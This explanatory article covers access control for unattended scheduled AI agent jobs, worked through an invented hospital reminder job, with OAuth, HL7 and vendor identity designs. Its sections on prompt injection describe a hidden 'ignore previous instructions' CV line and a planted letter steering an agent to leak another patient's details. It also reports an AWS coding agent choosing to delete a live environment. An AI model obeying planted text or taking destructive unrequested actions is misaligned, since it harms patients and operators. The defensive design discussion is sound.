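# Authorising scheduled AI jobs that run with no user present

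## Scheduled AI jobs and the absence of a user

An unattended job is a run of an AI agent that a schedule or queue starts, with no signed-in person available to respond while it runs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that combines a large language model with tools, credentials and an objective, then chooses actions to pursue that objective. Much of the work organisations give to unattended jobs is routine. For example, *Agent identity*, documentation from the workplace-agent vendor Glean, describes an agent that runs on its own schedule to sort new support tickets, comment on them and post a daily digest.

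Designers of access control, the part of computer security that determines who may do what, have mostly assumed that a user is present. The user signs in, an application lists the permissions it needs, and the user agrees or refuses. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains sign-in standards, argues that access tied to a user's session cannot support work that continues after the user has gone. Its example is an agent that spends days or weeks setting up a new employee. A nightly job is easier in that it may finish within an hour, but harder in that it has no user session even at the start.

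The example from here on is an invented hospital. At 02:00 each night, an AI job reads the previous day's discharge summaries (about 140), finds patients who have no follow-up appointment, and puts draft reminders in a nurse's work queue. An informatics analyst configured the job and the head of outpatient nursing owns it, but both are asleep when it runs.

### The parts of the job, and one run

The job has six parts. Its trigger is a timer. Its instructions are a page of plain English in which the analyst explained what counts as a follow-up appointment and how a reminder should read. The model is a language model, which can only take in and produce text. The tools are small pieces of ordinary code that connect the model to the hospital's systems. One fetches discharge summaries, one looks up a patient's appointments, and one adds a draft to the queue. The credential, such as a cryptographic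 key, proves to those systems that the program is the reminder job. The output is the drafts and a log of the run.

At 02:00 the timer starts the hospital's program. Microsoft's *Scenario*, a developer guide to batch processing with agents, has sample code for a nearly identical job, which runs every day at 2 AM, logs the start and launches the batch under the agent's own identifier. (The guide also covers jobs that don't run on a schedule, in which a loop takes up to ten messages off a queue, processes them, waits five seconds and checks again.) The hospital's program then presents its credential and receives an access token, a short-lived digital pass that it will show to each service it calls.

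Next the program sends the model the instructions and a description of the three tools. The model can only reply with text, which can include a request to use a tool with particular inputs, so it cannot open a medical record itself. When the model requests yesterday's summaries, the program runs the tool and attaches the token, and the records system checks the token before it returns anything. In Glean's product, Glean's servers add the secret used for such calls to the outgoing request, and it never enters the model's input.

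The summaries now go into the model's input and the cycle repeats. One summary ends with "cardiology clinic in six weeks", so the model requests that patient's appointments, finds none, writes a reminder and requests the tool that files drafts. Another leaves follow-up to the family doctor, so the model moves on. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same loop in general terms. An agent takes in instructions, uses them to gather more context, processes the results and may then act. It may exchange messages with the model many times before it returns a response.

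In the morning a nurse reads the drafts and chooses which to send. This review is useful, but it covers only the drafts. By the time the nurse logs in, the job has already read 140 people's medical summaries, and if it also opened other records, the queue might not show it.

### Identity, tokens and permissions

Two separate checks apply when a request reaches the records system. Authentication establishes whether the request comes from the reminder job rather than another program or an intruder. Authorisation determines whether the job may do what it has requested. The distinction matters more than usual for agents. *AI Identity* (2026) observes that an agent with flawless credentials can exceed its mandate the moment after authentication, because of a planted instruction, a mistaken tool call or a change in the model's behaviour between versions.

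A scheduled job authenticates as a service identity, an account or directory entry that belongs to a piece of software rather than a person. In many systems, its access token follows the OAuth standard. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, published by the internet standards body IETF, defines the token as "a string representing an access authorization issued to the client", where the client is the program. IETF's 2021 draft of the next version, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, states that the token stands for specific attributes such as scope and lifetime. A scope is a named permission, such as permission to read appointments. If the job's token carries that scope but none for changing appointments, the appointment system should refuse any change the model requests.

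Delegated access is the other arrangement, in which software acts for a named person and that person's permissions limit it. Microsoft illustrates the difference with a permission named Files.Read.All. An application that holds it as a delegated permission can read only the files that the signed-in user can open. An application that holds the permission of the same name for use without a user can read any file in the organisation. So when the user disappears, the hospital loses more than somebody to click "approve". It also loses a boundary, because the user's own permissions had been trimming the software's reach without anyone having to think about it. Microsoft's *Understanding application-only access* accordingly describes access without a user as broader and more powerful in most cases, and advises developers to use it only where they need it. (A person's account can be far too broad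 for the task as well, which is one of the troubles with running a job on it.)

Something else has to limit the job's access, and the usual guide is least privilege. NIST's glossary entry *least privilege* defines it as restricting users, and processes that act for them, to the minimum access their assigned tasks require. Organisations have seldom achieved this. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the idea to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975 and explains that enterprises settled for permissions by role because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task. A nurse, for example, keeps the same access all day whatever she is doing.

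*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to scope an agent's permissions to the current task rather than to a persistent identity. This should suit a nightly job better than a nurse, because the job's task is the same every night and somebody wrote it down beforehand. For the reminder job, the two scopes are nearly the same as long as its identity has only that one task. They differ once someone reuses the identity for a second job because it already has access to the records.

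### How this differs from an ordinary nightly script

Hospitals ran jobs at 02:00 long before language models existed. An ordinary script might compare a table of discharges with a table of appointments and list the patients who appear only in the first. It makes the same kinds of call every night, and an auditor can list everything it can do by reading the code. If the hospital recorded follow-up needs in a structured database field, the script would be the better choice and most of the difficulty would go away. A model is useful because doctors write follow-up needs in prose, with conditions attached.

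The drawback is that the code no longer fixes the sequence of actions. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) contrast conventional systems, whose call graphs are fixed in code, with agents, whose control flow takes shape at run time from text that mixes instructions with whatever the agent has just read. The analyst can list the reminder job's tools, but she cannot predict which patients' appointments it will look up, in what order, or whether an ambiguous summary will lead it to open an older record.

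A scheduled job can go wrong without anyone acting maliciously. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 11 language-model agents across 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the 11 picked a tool with more privilege than the task needed in over 30% of cases. Agents may use a stronger tool when one is available, which is a reason not to give them one they don't need. How to do this in general is unsettled. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable at deployment. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), offers a summary of the replies and still lists the project as soliciting comments.

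The job also reads text that other people wrote, which exposes it to prompt injection, where an agent wrongly follows text in the material it reads as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview, and the model complies. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the AI system but writes something that the system later processes.

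Discharge summaries are a good place to plant instructions for an agent because they contain paragraphs from several clinicians, letters pasted in from other clinics, and sometimes the patient's own words. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that an attacker only needs to place content where the agent will find it, such as in a document or database record. Suppose a pasted letter tells any automated reader to look up a second patient and copy that patient's address into the reminder. The model may do so, even though the letter's writer had the right to decide what the letter said but no authority to redefine the agent's task. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) makes the same argument about web pages and tool data.

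Databases had a similar problem with confusing data and commands, and programmers fixed it by making the database engine treat the two differently. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix. A model has no separate category for instructions and only predicts what comes next in a stream of text, so training and warning labels can reduce the risk but not remove it. The April 2026 survey cites benchmarks with attack success rates above 60% across leading models, but those models are no longer the leading ones, so the figure should not be read as a current failure rate. A successful attack also does not always harm a patient. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark for medical prompt injection, warns that the usual success measure counts trivial compliance, such as a change of format, together with serious clinical harm.

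It is more useful to assume the attack works, as David C recommends, and consider what an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. With the hospital's three tools, the attacker could read summaries and appointments and put misleading or indiscreet drafts in front of a nurse. A fourth tool that sends email would make the harm worse, because the attacker could send patient records out of the hospital before anyone woke up. David C also cites a rule from Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. Taken literally, the rule would halt the reminder job at the first pasted letter from an outside clinic, because the clinic has no right to see the hospital's appointment book. The job needs more privilege than the people whose text it reads, and the practical problem is finding the least extra privilege it can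 work with.

### Four questions to settle before 02:00

When a nurse types a request to an assistant under her own sign-in, that sign-in settles a good deal at once. The assistant acts as her or for her, she gave the instruction, she can explain it afterwards, and her permissions cap what happens. Without her, the hospital needs four separate answers, in advance:

1. Which identity does the job act under? A service identity of its own in the hospital's directory.
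2. Who configured it? The informatics analyst. The configurer is the person who created or last changed the job's instructions, schedule, tools or permissions.
3. Who answers for it? The head of outpatient nursing. The owner is the named person or group that answers for the job and decides whether it continues.
4. What may it do at most? Read the previous day's discharge summaries, read those patients' appointments, and add drafts to one work queue.

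The answers can easily differ. Glean's audit log records the user or schedule that started each run, which helps when a person started it. For the reminder job, the entry would name only a timer, not a person who could explain the run. Glean also points out that scheduled agents run from end to end without confirmation for each run, so control has to move to who may create and publish them. An analyst who rewrites the job's instructions can change what it does with its access without changing any permissions. The analyst knows how the job works but is probably not the person to judge whether the reminders are good for patients.

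The permissions themselves take the form of a service grant, a standing authorisation that goes to the job's own service identity and states what the job may do. The term is descriptive and comes from no standard. It differs from the "task grant" in Zhou and Zhang's survey, by which a user hands an agent part of the user's own authority; here no user's authority is on loan. Products have their own vocabulary, and the words do not line up:

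- Microsoft's "application permission", or "app role", names the permission, and in general only an administrator or the owner of the service concerned can consent to it.
- Glean's "service credential" bundles more together: Glean describes it as a shared, non-human identity that an administrator creates and limits to specific data and actions.
- "Service account", in Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents*, names the account an agent runs as, and the permissions come from roles that attach to it.
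- Alation's *Identity and permissions*, from a maker of data catalogues, uses "machine-to-machine OAuth" for scheduled flows with no user present, and warns administrators to choose the assigned role deliberately because it sets the ceiling for the integration.

Having a service grant does not make a job safe. Files.Read.All without a user is also a service grant, and a terrible one for sending reminders. The fourth question calls for a permission ceiling, which is the most that a job may ever do, fixed by someone outside the AI model before the run starts. Giving the job no tool or permission for sending messages is part of that ceiling, but a line in the analyst's instructions such as "never contact patients directly" is not, because the model may misread it and a pasted letter may contradict it.

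## Running the job on a person's account

The quickest way for the informatics analyst to get the reminder job running is to let it use her own account. She can already open discharge summaries and appointments, and she probably used that access to test the instructions. Nobody has to set up a new account or permissions. When the job runs at 02:00, the records system treats its requests as hers and returns the same data she would get during the day.

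A scheduled job can't type the user's password or answer the prompt on her phone, so she has to leave it a credential. One option is a refresh token. She signs in once and approves the access the program requests, and the sign-in service gives the program an access token and a refresh token, which lasts much longer. The program stores the refresh token and exchanges it each night for a new access token. A cruder option is a personal access token, a long string of characters that she generates on a service's settings page and pastes into the job's configuration. Anyone who presents that string can act as her until it expires or she cancels it.

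The analyst can also link her account to an agent platform through a consent screen and let the platform manage the tokens. Arcade.dev, which sells this service, describes a user who grants access once and an agent that later acts under the same authority, with tokens that renew automatically overnight. All of these are forms of delegated access, and nothing in the resulting token indicates that the analyst is absent.

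Setting up a separate account for the job takes more work than using a person's. Under Glean's instructions, an administrator creates an account in the target system, limits its access, registers the credential with Glean and decides which colleagues may use it. Only then can a builder attach it to an agent. If nobody does this, a Glean agent runs as whoever invoked it. An analyst who needs a working job quickly will link her own account.

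Scientists had a version of this arrangement in the early 2000s, when grid computing let them send long calculations to computers at other institutions. *Fine-Grained Authorization for Job Execution in the Grid*, by Keahey, Welch and colleagues, describes how version 2 of the Globus Toolkit ran these jobs. The toolkit's Gatekeeper component checked the researcher's grid credential, looked up the matching local account in a file and started the job under that account. The operating system then limited the job to what the account allowed. Keahey and colleagues objected that these limits came from the account and not from the rights the researcher had presented with the request, which made enforcement "largely accidental".

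Their remedy was a policy about the job itself. In their example, one researcher could start only two named programs, from one directory, on fewer than four processors, and a colleague could cancel any job that carried a particular tag. Previously, only the person who submitted a job could cancel it. The reminder job needs such a policy, and the analyst's account doesn't supply one.

### Whose account current products use

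Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, can save a prompt along with the code repositories and outside services it needs, and run it on a timer. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* described each of these saved jobs, or routines, as belonging to one person's account. Code changes on the hosting site GitHub and messages in the workplace chat service Slack appeared under that person's name. Claude did not stop for approval during a run and could use every tool from the included services, even those that make changes.

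By November, Anthropic had renamed these routines "scheduled tasks" and changed some details. The account arrangement is the same, and Anthropic still tells users that whatever a task does through their linked services "appears as you". Runs now normally start in an automatic mode, where a second model allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for approval. Some actions still stop the run until somebody answers.

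Anthropic has also specified that Claude treats the saved prompt as the run's assignment but not as live input from the user, so the prompt can't serve as approval for anything during the run. This seems right to me as a general rule for unattended jobs. The analyst's account gives the job her access, but no one can infer from her decision to schedule it last month whether she would agree to a particular action tonight.

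Anthropic made the opposite choice for Claude Tag, a version of Claude that a team shares in its Slack channels. Scheduled jobs there are also called "routines", which invites confusion. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains that in a channel, Claude has its own account in each system it uses. A routine runs with the channel's access, and anyone in the channel can edit or disable it. According to Anthropic's June 2026 documentation, the routine keeps running if its creator leaves the organisation, but stops if somebody removes the creator from the channel, even though it doesn't use the creator's access.

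Private messages to Claude Tag run on the user's own account and connections. In July, Anthropic stated that personal connections never applied in channels. Anthropic now lets Claude use a person's own connections for a task they give it in a channel, if they have allowed it. A page of personal notes, *Claude Tag*, dates this change to September. Routines, as Anthropic defines them, still run with the channel's access, not the creator's.

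OpenAI leaves the choice to whoever builds the agent. Its workspace agents are agents that colleagues can share inside ChatGPT and run on a schedule. For each connected app, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* offers two settings. With an "end-user account", each person who runs the agent signs in as themselves. With an "agent-owned account", the agent uses one shared connection. The second name is misleading, because the account behind the connection can be the builder's own. OpenAI advises builders to use a service account where possible, and not to use a personal account unless they understand the risks. (Actions that change something ask for approval by default.)

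The end-user setting requires a user who can sign in. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), agents in Slack and other non-interactive settings generally rely on shared or builder-configured connections, because Slack can't pause a run while somebody signs in. A run at 02:00 has much the same problem, so a builder without a service account may well use her own account. Administrators can withhold the right to publish agents with such connections. They have good reason to be careful about granting it, because teammates with editing rights can change an agent's instructions and publish a new version, which could then do something in the builder's name that she never asked for.

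OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own devices, goes further than any of these. By default, its "heartbeat" prompts the model every 30 minutes to work through a checklist and deal with whatever needs attention. If nothing does, the model returns a fixed reply, which the software hides. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues note in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) that an OpenClaw agent on a personal machine has access by default to all the files, credentials and services there, so the user doesn't have to link an account. They ran their own two-week study, in which twenty researchers tried to break such agents, on separate virtual machines, where a user can grant access one service at a time.

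Most of the restraints on a heartbeat run are text instructions. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, examined OpenClaw's source code as of March 2026 and found that it puts the user's list of boundaries into the model's input, where a planted instruction can override them. The sandbox that isolates the agent from the rest of the machine is off by default. Agents can also edit their own instruction files, so an agent could in principle write the checklist for its next heartbeat. Shapira and colleagues rarely, if ever, saw agents do this without explicit instructions from a person.

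### More access than the task needs

The analyst's account has broad access because she maintains templates, investigates faults and answers questions from a dozen clinics. The reminder job needs only a small part of that access. If it runs on her account with all her permissions, someone who plants an instruction in a pasted letter can try to exploit the permissions the job doesn't need. Glean describes the same problem with an agent that inherits all of an executive's access.

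What the job can do depends partly on how people link their accounts. A delegated access token allows only actions that both its scopes and the person's own permissions allow, so the analyst could give the job a scope for reading appointments and none for changing them. This works only if the appointment system offers such a scope and the analyst chooses it. Defaults often give broader access. For example, a new Claude Code task includes all of a person's connected services until she removes the ones it doesn't need.

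A person's seniority can also weaken limits that someone else has set. In June, Anthropic let a routine push code only to branches (separate lines of work in a repository) with a special prefix, unless the user lifted the restriction. As of November, Claude still uses the prefix, but the prompt can direct it to other branches, and Anthropic refers users to GitHub's branch rules for a firm limit. For runs on Anthropic's servers, GitHub applies those rules to the access the person connected, so if she can bypass a rule, her job can too.

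An incident at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, shows the risk of giving an agent its operator's permissions. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make some changes the previous December. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was down for 13 hours. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave them the same permissions. It adds that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

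Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said that the disruption was limited to one service, the cost-reporting tool Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that it had received no customer inquiries. It also rejected the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. A spokesperson confirmed the December outage to Reuters, but TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a live environment.

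None of these accounts describes a scheduled job. Engineers allowed Kiro to make the changes, so the incident isn't evidence of how often unattended jobs go wrong. It is relevant to borrowed permissions, and on that subject Amazon and the newspaper's sources disagree less than their statements suggest. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and the newspaper's sources described a tool that shared its operator's permissions. Amazon is right that a person could have done the same damage with that role. But if the newspaper's account is correct, nobody asked for a deletion; the agent chose it to finish the task, and the engineer's permissions allowed it.

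Amazon then required peer review for access to live systems. A year after the outage, AWS previewed separate identities for individual agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*.

### The wrong name in the log

Suppose a patient complains that somebody opened her record without a reason. The hospital's privacy officer finds the analyst's name beside an entry at 02:06, but the analyst truthfully says she was asleep. It is worse if the analyst does look up a neighbour one night, because the entry resembles the job's entries and she can claim that the job did it, which is hard to disprove. Glean acknowledges that, by default, an agent's actions are indistinguishable from the user's.

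A platform can keep a better log of its own. Arcade.dev, for example, records the user, the delegated scope, the inputs and outputs, and the policy decision for each action. That would probably answer the privacy officer's question, if she knew the platform existed and could access its log. On OpenClaw she might not be able to trust the log, because Ge reports that a compromised agent can overwrite or delete its entries. If the agent has a separate account, the log she would check first shows which actions were the agent's and which were the person's. Anthropic recommends a separate account for Claude Tag partly for this reason, and partly because an administrator can then revoke the agent's access without affecting anyone else's.

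Running a job on a person's account also interferes with the rule that one person makes a change and another approves it. Suppose the hospital applies this rule to reminder templates, and the job drafts a new one overnight on the analyst's account. She reads and approves it in the morning, but the log lists her as both author and approver. Some software would refuse the approval. GitHub, for example, doesn't let people approve their own pull requests (proposed code changes), and a Claude Code task opens pull requests under its user's name.

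An auditor should worry more about a log that wrongly appears to show independent approval. If the job runs on a colleague's account, the analyst can write its instructions and approve its output, and the log will show two people even though only one made any decisions. Giving the job its own account makes the log more accurate but doesn't add a second person. The analyst could still approve the output of a job she configured, unless the rule also treats whoever configured the job as an author.

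### When the account stops working

A job that runs on a person's account can stop when that person resets their password, changes departments or resigns. Glean warns that scheduled agents fail silently when the user's token expires. If the GitHub connection is missing or expired, Claude Code skips the task's runs for up to 72 hours and resumes them if the person reconnects in that time. After that, the task turns off, and the person has to reconnect GitHub and turn it back on. A nightly job would miss three runs in 72 hours, and that time could pass over a long weekend.

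A silent failure is a particular problem for the reminder job because an empty queue could also mean that every patient has an appointment. A status display may not show the failure, since Claude Code marks a run as succeeded if the session ended without a reported failure. Missing tools and work that Claude couldn't complete appear only in the transcript. The nurse would have to notice that it was odd for 140 discharges to produce no drafts, and then know whom to ask.

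Scheduled jobs can also miss runs for reasons unrelated to credentials. Shapira and colleagues found that OpenClaw's heartbeats and scheduled tasks were buggy and frequently failed to start, although an update during the study fixed some of this. A service identity would not have prevented those failures. It does remove the dependence on one employee's sign-in, and so the temptation to keep a former employee's account open because several jobs still need it.

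### Where delegated access is the better choice

Arcade.dev argues for running background agents on delegated access. It sells software for this, but its argument has merit. A service account with broad, fixed permissions exposes everything it can reach if someone steals its credential, and its actions can't be traced to a particular user. With delegated access, Arcade.dev can check the person's current permissions at each action, not just those they had at set-up. If a doctor loses access to a ward's records, her agent loses it on its next call. When an action needs consent that she hasn't given, the agent pauses that action and sends her a link.

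The check will be out of date if the information it uses is, so the customer has to connect Arcade.dev to the systems that hold people's permissions. The comparison is also with a badly designed service account, and an administrator can design one with narrow permissions.

For a personal task, though, delegated access is better. For example, a job might summarise a doctor's mail at 07:00 and show the summary only to her. The mailbox is hers, so her permissions are a sensible outer limit. The log identifies the person the job serves, and the job ought to stop if she leaves the hospital. A service identity would need permission to read her mail, and if twenty colleagues wanted the same summary, it could end up with access to twenty-one mailboxes. The doctor should still withhold any scope that lets the job send mail, since strangers write much of what she receives.

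The reminder job is different because it belongs to the outpatient department. If the analyst moves to finance, she should lose access to discharge summaries that day, but patients should still get their reminders. A check of her current permissions at 02:00 would correctly block the job, and the reminders would stop.

Delegated access also fits poorly when several people direct the same agent. Anthropic argues in the case of Claude Tag that no single person's permissions would be right all of the time in a shared channel. OpenAI warns that if a builder uses her own connections, anyone who can use the agent may be able to read data or take actions through them, as her. Anthropic claims that with separate service accounts a shared channel can "never become a side door into someone's private documents". That claim now needs qualifying, because people can choose to lend their own connections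 to a request in a channel.

The hospital could move the reminder job to the account of the head of outpatient nursing, who at least owns the job. But her account also has much more access than the job needs, the job would stop working when she left, and the log would show her reading 140 discharge summaries every night.

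## Giving the job its own identity and credential

The hospital can avoid most of these problems by registering the reminder job under its own service identity. An administrator creates the identity and gives the job a way to prove it at 02:00, so nobody has to leave a personal credential for the job to use.

### A token with no user in it

*OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) includes a procedure for this, called the client credentials grant, which consists of one request and one reply.

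The job sends the request to an authorisation server, the service that issues access tokens for the hospital's systems. The request must include the grant type and may list the requested scopes. It must also authenticate the job, which in Hardt's example means sending an identifier and a secret, much like a username and password. The server checks the secret, then checks whether the job may use that grant type and have those scopes. If both checks pass, it returns an access token and the token's lifetime in seconds (3,600 in the example). Otherwise it returns an error code, such as `invalid_client` when authentication fails or `invalid_scope` when the job requests a scope it may not have.

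With delegated access, the server issues a token because a person approved the program's request. In the client credentials grant, the job's proof of identity replaces that approval. No user takes part, so the server has no user to name in the token. Hardt also advises servers not to issue a refresh token here. The job doesn't need one because it can authenticate again.

Before the reminder job makes its first request, somebody has to decide that it may read patients' records. Hardt allows a program to use this grant for resources it controls, or for someone else's if the parties have arranged this with the authorisation server in advance, but the standard doesn't specify how to arrange it. The hospital needs its own record of who made the decision, because the standard doesn't require the token to name that person.

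Hardt points out that the standard also gives the receiving system no way to check that the program presenting a token is the one that obtained it. Anyone who steals the reminder job's token can generally act as the job until the token expires.

### The reminder job's request, field by field

Health-record systems have a stricter version of this grant. HL7, a standards organisation for health data, maintains FHIR, which divides records into types such as Appointment and gives programs a common way to request them. HL7's *Backend Services* covers programs that use a FHIR server without a user. One of its examples, similar to the reminder job, is a service that works out which patients are in hospital, reviews their new laboratory results and generates alerts. The specification is part of SMART App Launch, whose current version HL7 lists as 2.2.0.

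The hospital first generates a pair of cryptographic keys. The job signs messages with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check those signatures but can't produce them. HL7's *Client Authentication* requires the job's operator to register the public key with the authorisation server, and the job receives an identifier in return. HL7 strongly prefers that the operator publish the key at a secure web address, where the server can fetch the latest version, and strongly discourages handing over a fixed copy. Publishing the key lets the hospital change keys without registering again. But anyone who takes control of the address could publish their own key, so the address needs careful protection too.

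At 02:00 the job prepares a short statement about itself, called an assertion, and signs it with the private key. Leaving out some technical details, the assertion contains:

```
iss   discharge-reminder-job
sub   discharge-reminder-job
aud   (the authorisation server's token URL)
exp   02:05:00
jti   (a random string, never used before)
```

The issuer (`iss`) and subject (`sub`) are the same because the job is making a statement about itself. The audience (`aud`) is the server that should accept the assertion. The expiry time (`exp`), which is really a count of seconds, can be at most five minutes ahead. The job then sends its token request, shown here before encoding:

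```
grant_type=client_credentials
scope=system/DocumentReference.rs system/Appointment.rs system/Task.c
client_assertion_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:client-assertion-type:jwt-bearer
client_assertion=(the signed assertion)
```

A DocumentReference is a catalogue entry for a document, such as a discharge summary. A Task is an item of work, in this case a draft in the nurse's queue. The letters `rs` stand for read and search, and `c` stands for create, so the job can add drafts but can't read or change what is already in the queue. The `system/` prefix means the access doesn't depend on a particular user or patient.

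The server finds the registered key and uses it to check the signature. It confirms that the job's identifier is registered and that the assertion is still valid. It also checks that the job hasn't used the same `jti` before, so someone who copies a used assertion can't use it again. Finally, it checks that the requested scopes fall within those the hospital has pre-authorised. The response must list the scopes granted, because they can differ from those requested.

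HL7 advises a token lifetime of no more than 300 seconds. If the reminder job runs for 40 minutes, it will need at least eight tokens, each with a new assertion. A program can renew tokens easily, and the short lifetime gives the hospital a fairly quick way to stop the job. If an administrator removes the registration at 02:20, the job can't get another token, and the one it has will expire by 02:25.

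The scope `system/DocumentReference.rs` covers more than yesterday's discharge summaries. HL7's *SMART App Launch* explains that a similar scope lets a program read and search everything of the named type within the data that the server's configuration opens to it. The hospital has to set this boundary in its records system. HL7 acknowledged in version 2.0.0 that neither SMART nor FHIR has a way to model these underlying permissions, so much depends on what the hospital's supplier offers.

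Records can also contain links to other servers. HL7 warns against blindly following such a link and sending the access token along, because the other server could steal it. For an AI job, the code of the tool that fetches documents should check whether the linked server may receive the token. The model shouldn't decide this, because the link comes from the same material that might contain a planted instruction.

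HL7's rule for the audience field conflicts with a newer one. HL7 requires the token URL, the address to which the job sends its request. Jones, Campbell and colleagues (2026) forbid this in *Updates to OAuth 2.0 JSON Web Token (JWT) Client Authentication*. They require the authorisation server's issuer identifier, a separate address that names the server as a whole, and tell servers to reject anything else. Their rule addresses a vulnerability that three researchers at the University of Stuttgart disclosed to the OAuth working group in January 2025. A program can verify a server's issuer identifier but can't directly verify the other addresses the server advertises, so an attacker might get the program to produce an assertion that a different server would accept.

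Jones and colleagues expect programs that follow the new rule to work with older servers too, but a records server that follows HL7's text literally and accepts only the token URL may reject them. The hospital should ask its supplier which value the server accepts before the first run, because a mismatch would prevent the job from getting a token, and the nurse's queue would be empty.

### A valid token and a bad request

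The pasted letter that asks for a second patient's details could still expose them under this design. If the model requests that patient's appointments, the tool attaches the job's token, which is genuine and includes the scope for reading appointments. The appointment system then returns the data unless the hospital has limited which patients the job can look up.

The credential proves that the reminder job is making the call, but not that the call is sensible. A stronger key or a shorter token lifetime wouldn't have helped, since both protect against impersonation. The correct job would at least be recorded in the log.

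Even this depends on each job having its own identity. Suppose a developer sets up a nightly job to check the pharmacy's discharge prescriptions and reuses the reminder job's identifier and key because they already work. An administrator then adds a scope for reading prescriptions. Each job can still request only the scopes it needs, but the server can't distinguish between the two, so it will grant either one the full set. A planted instruction in the reminder job could then expose prescriptions if the program requests every available scope and has a tool that can read them. The log shows the same name for both jobs, and an administrator who disables one at 02:20 also disables the other.

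A hospital can register the pharmacy's job separately, but doing this for fifty such jobs is tedious, and each registration adds another credential that somebody has to store and replace.

### Replacing the stored secret with proof of location

A job that authenticates with a secret must be able to read it at 02:00 with no user present. The secret may be stored in a configuration file, and copies can end up in backups or source code. Hardt warns that a malicious program can impersonate another that fails to keep its credentials confidential. A private key is safer because the job never sends it, but anyone who can read the key file can still copy it.

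Workload identity federation removes the stored secret by relying on the platform that runs the job, such as a cloud provider. An administrator first sets the authorisation server to trust that platform's identity tokens only for a particular workload, or running program. When the reminder job starts, it requests a short-lived token signed by the platform and presents it to the authorisation server. The server checks the signature and compares the workload with the administrator's rule, then issues an access token. The hospital doesn't need to store a password in a file, and a thief who copied the job's files couldn't use them to get an access token from another machine.

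Microsoft's version for programs in its Azure cloud is called a managed identity. The program gets its token from the Azure Instance Metadata Service, and Azure stores and replaces the underlying credentials.

SPIFFE is an open standard that does something similar across different platforms. It gives each workload a name made up of the organisation's trust domain and a path for the program. In SPIRE, a common implementation, a small service on each machine first proves which machine it is on. When a program requests an identity, the service inspects the program from outside, for example by checking which system account started it or which container image it came from. If these details match an entry an administrator has made, the program receives a short-lived certificate or signed token containing its name. The program doesn't need a secret to make the request, and the service replaces the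 certificate or token before it expires.

The IETF draft *AI-Auth* (2026) recommends using SPIFFE and OAuth to authenticate and authorise AI agents instead of inventing a separate system. This seems reasonable for the reminder job, because the program that calls the model is ordinary software on an ordinary machine, and SPIFFE can identify it like any other program.

These methods prove where a program is running and, in some cases, which code it started from. Anyone who can run their own code in the same place may be able to get the same identity. The administrator's rule can also be too loose, for example if it accepts every program in the hospital's cloud account. The platform's check may not cover the job's instructions. If the analyst keeps them in a separate document and rewrites them, the platform will still identify the job as the same one.

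The hospital may not be able to use federation directly with its records system. HL7 requires the assertion to name the job as both issuer and subject, but a platform's token normally names the platform as issuer. One workaround is to keep the job's private key in a key-management service, which the job accesses with its platform identity and which signs assertions on request. The job then never handles the key, although a program that obtained the job's identity could still request signatures.

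### Microsoft's blueprints and exchange tokens

Microsoft Entra ID is a directory and sign-in service that many organisations use for their staff. Its newer part for AI agents, Entra Agent ID, separates the identity that has the permissions from the credential that proves it. Each agent has an agent identity, which is a service identity in the directory with no credential of its own. The credential belongs to an agent identity blueprint, a template for agents of the same kind. In Microsoft's example, a company has a blueprint for sales assistants and a separate agent identity for each sales team.

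Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* sets out how such an agent gets a token without a user. If the hospital had a blueprint for reminder agents, its outpatient job would go through two steps:

1. The program authenticates as the blueprint, using a managed identity, a certificate or a secret. It names the outpatient agent identity in a field called `fmi_path`, and Entra returns an exchange token for that identity.
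2. The program sends a second request as the outpatient agent identity, with the exchange token as its proof. Entra checks that the identity belongs to the blueprint and returns the final access token, which the program can use with the hospital's systems.

Both steps use the client credentials grant. The final token represents the outpatient agent, with the permissions an administrator has given it. Microsoft's pages differ on how Entra links the exchange token to the blueprint. The page on autonomous agents puts the blueprint in the audience field, while *Agent OAuth flows* puts it in the `azp` field. Most developers won't need to know this, because Microsoft recommends using its libraries and warns that writing the exchange by hand is error-prone.

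Some systems accept only user accounts. An agent needs one to have a mailbox, for example. In these cases, an agent identity can have a second account, which Microsoft calls an agent's user account. The program gets a delegated token for this account in an additional third step. A log might then show a user at 02:06 even though no person was involved, so the hospital should give the account a name that identifies it as an agent.

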